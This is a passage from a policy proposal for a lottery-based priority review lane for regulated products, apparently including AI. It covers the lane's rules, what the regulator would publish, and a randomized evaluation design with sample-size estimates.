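5. **Other applicants.** Developers who miss out in the draw go straight to ordinary review and can't enter the same product again.
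6. **Benefit.** A slot moves the application to the front of the line without reducing the hours of review. The regulator offers only as many slots as its reviewers can handle.
7. **Changes.** If the developer changes the product in a way that could affect the test results, it must repeat the affected tests.
8. **Release.** The product first goes to a limited number of users. It reaches more only after the regulator accepts a follow-up report, and permission to sell it lapses if the report is more than 60 days late.
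9. **Faults.** A developer that reports a fault promptly regains its benefit after repairing it. One that hides a fault or a failed test loses the benefit for good.
10. **Closing the lane.** The number of slots falls gradually over the last two years, so that no single window becomes a final deadline.

The fifth item matters because a developer that could enter every draw would gain extra chances by starting early. The last item rewards companies that come forward in the lane's first years, and it avoids the kind of surge that came before the childhood voucher program was due to expire.

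A quarterly window would be too slow for frontier models, whose lead usually lasts less than two months. If the government ever required approval for them, it would do better to hire enough review teams to start every review immediately than to offer slots.

#### What the regulator should publish

To show whether the lane shortens testing, the regulator would need to publish the following for every application, including those that failed or lost the draw:

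- the dates when safety testing began and ended, and when the developer filed
- the tests the developer ran, the number of cases in each and the version of the product it tested
- the result of the entry check and the reasons for any refusal
- the result of the draw, the hours of review and the date of the decision
- the number of users after release, and the date and severity of each fault

It could delay publishing commercially sensitive details, but researchers would need access to them sooner.

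The draw would provide a fair test of quick review, because only luck would separate the winners from the losers among applicants that passed the entry check. The regulator would have to check the losers' files later to the same standard to keep the comparison fair. If the winners' products had more faults after release than the losers', going first had probably made the review worse.

But the draw couldn't show whether the lane had shortened pre-submission testing, because winners and losers all tested in the hope of a slot. To measure that, the regulator could open the lane to different product types at different times, in random order, and compare testing times for types with and without access. Researchers could also look for tests that ended unusually early just before a window closed.

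Researchers would get an answer much sooner from testing times than from counts of faults. They would need about 590 products in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in serious faults from 2 to 5 percent of products. They would need only about 44 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in average testing time from 7.8 to 6 months, if testing times have a standard deviation of 3 months and products of the same type don't closely resemble each other. The regulator should start collecting testing times well before it announces the lane, because developers may begin to hurry as soon as they hear about it.
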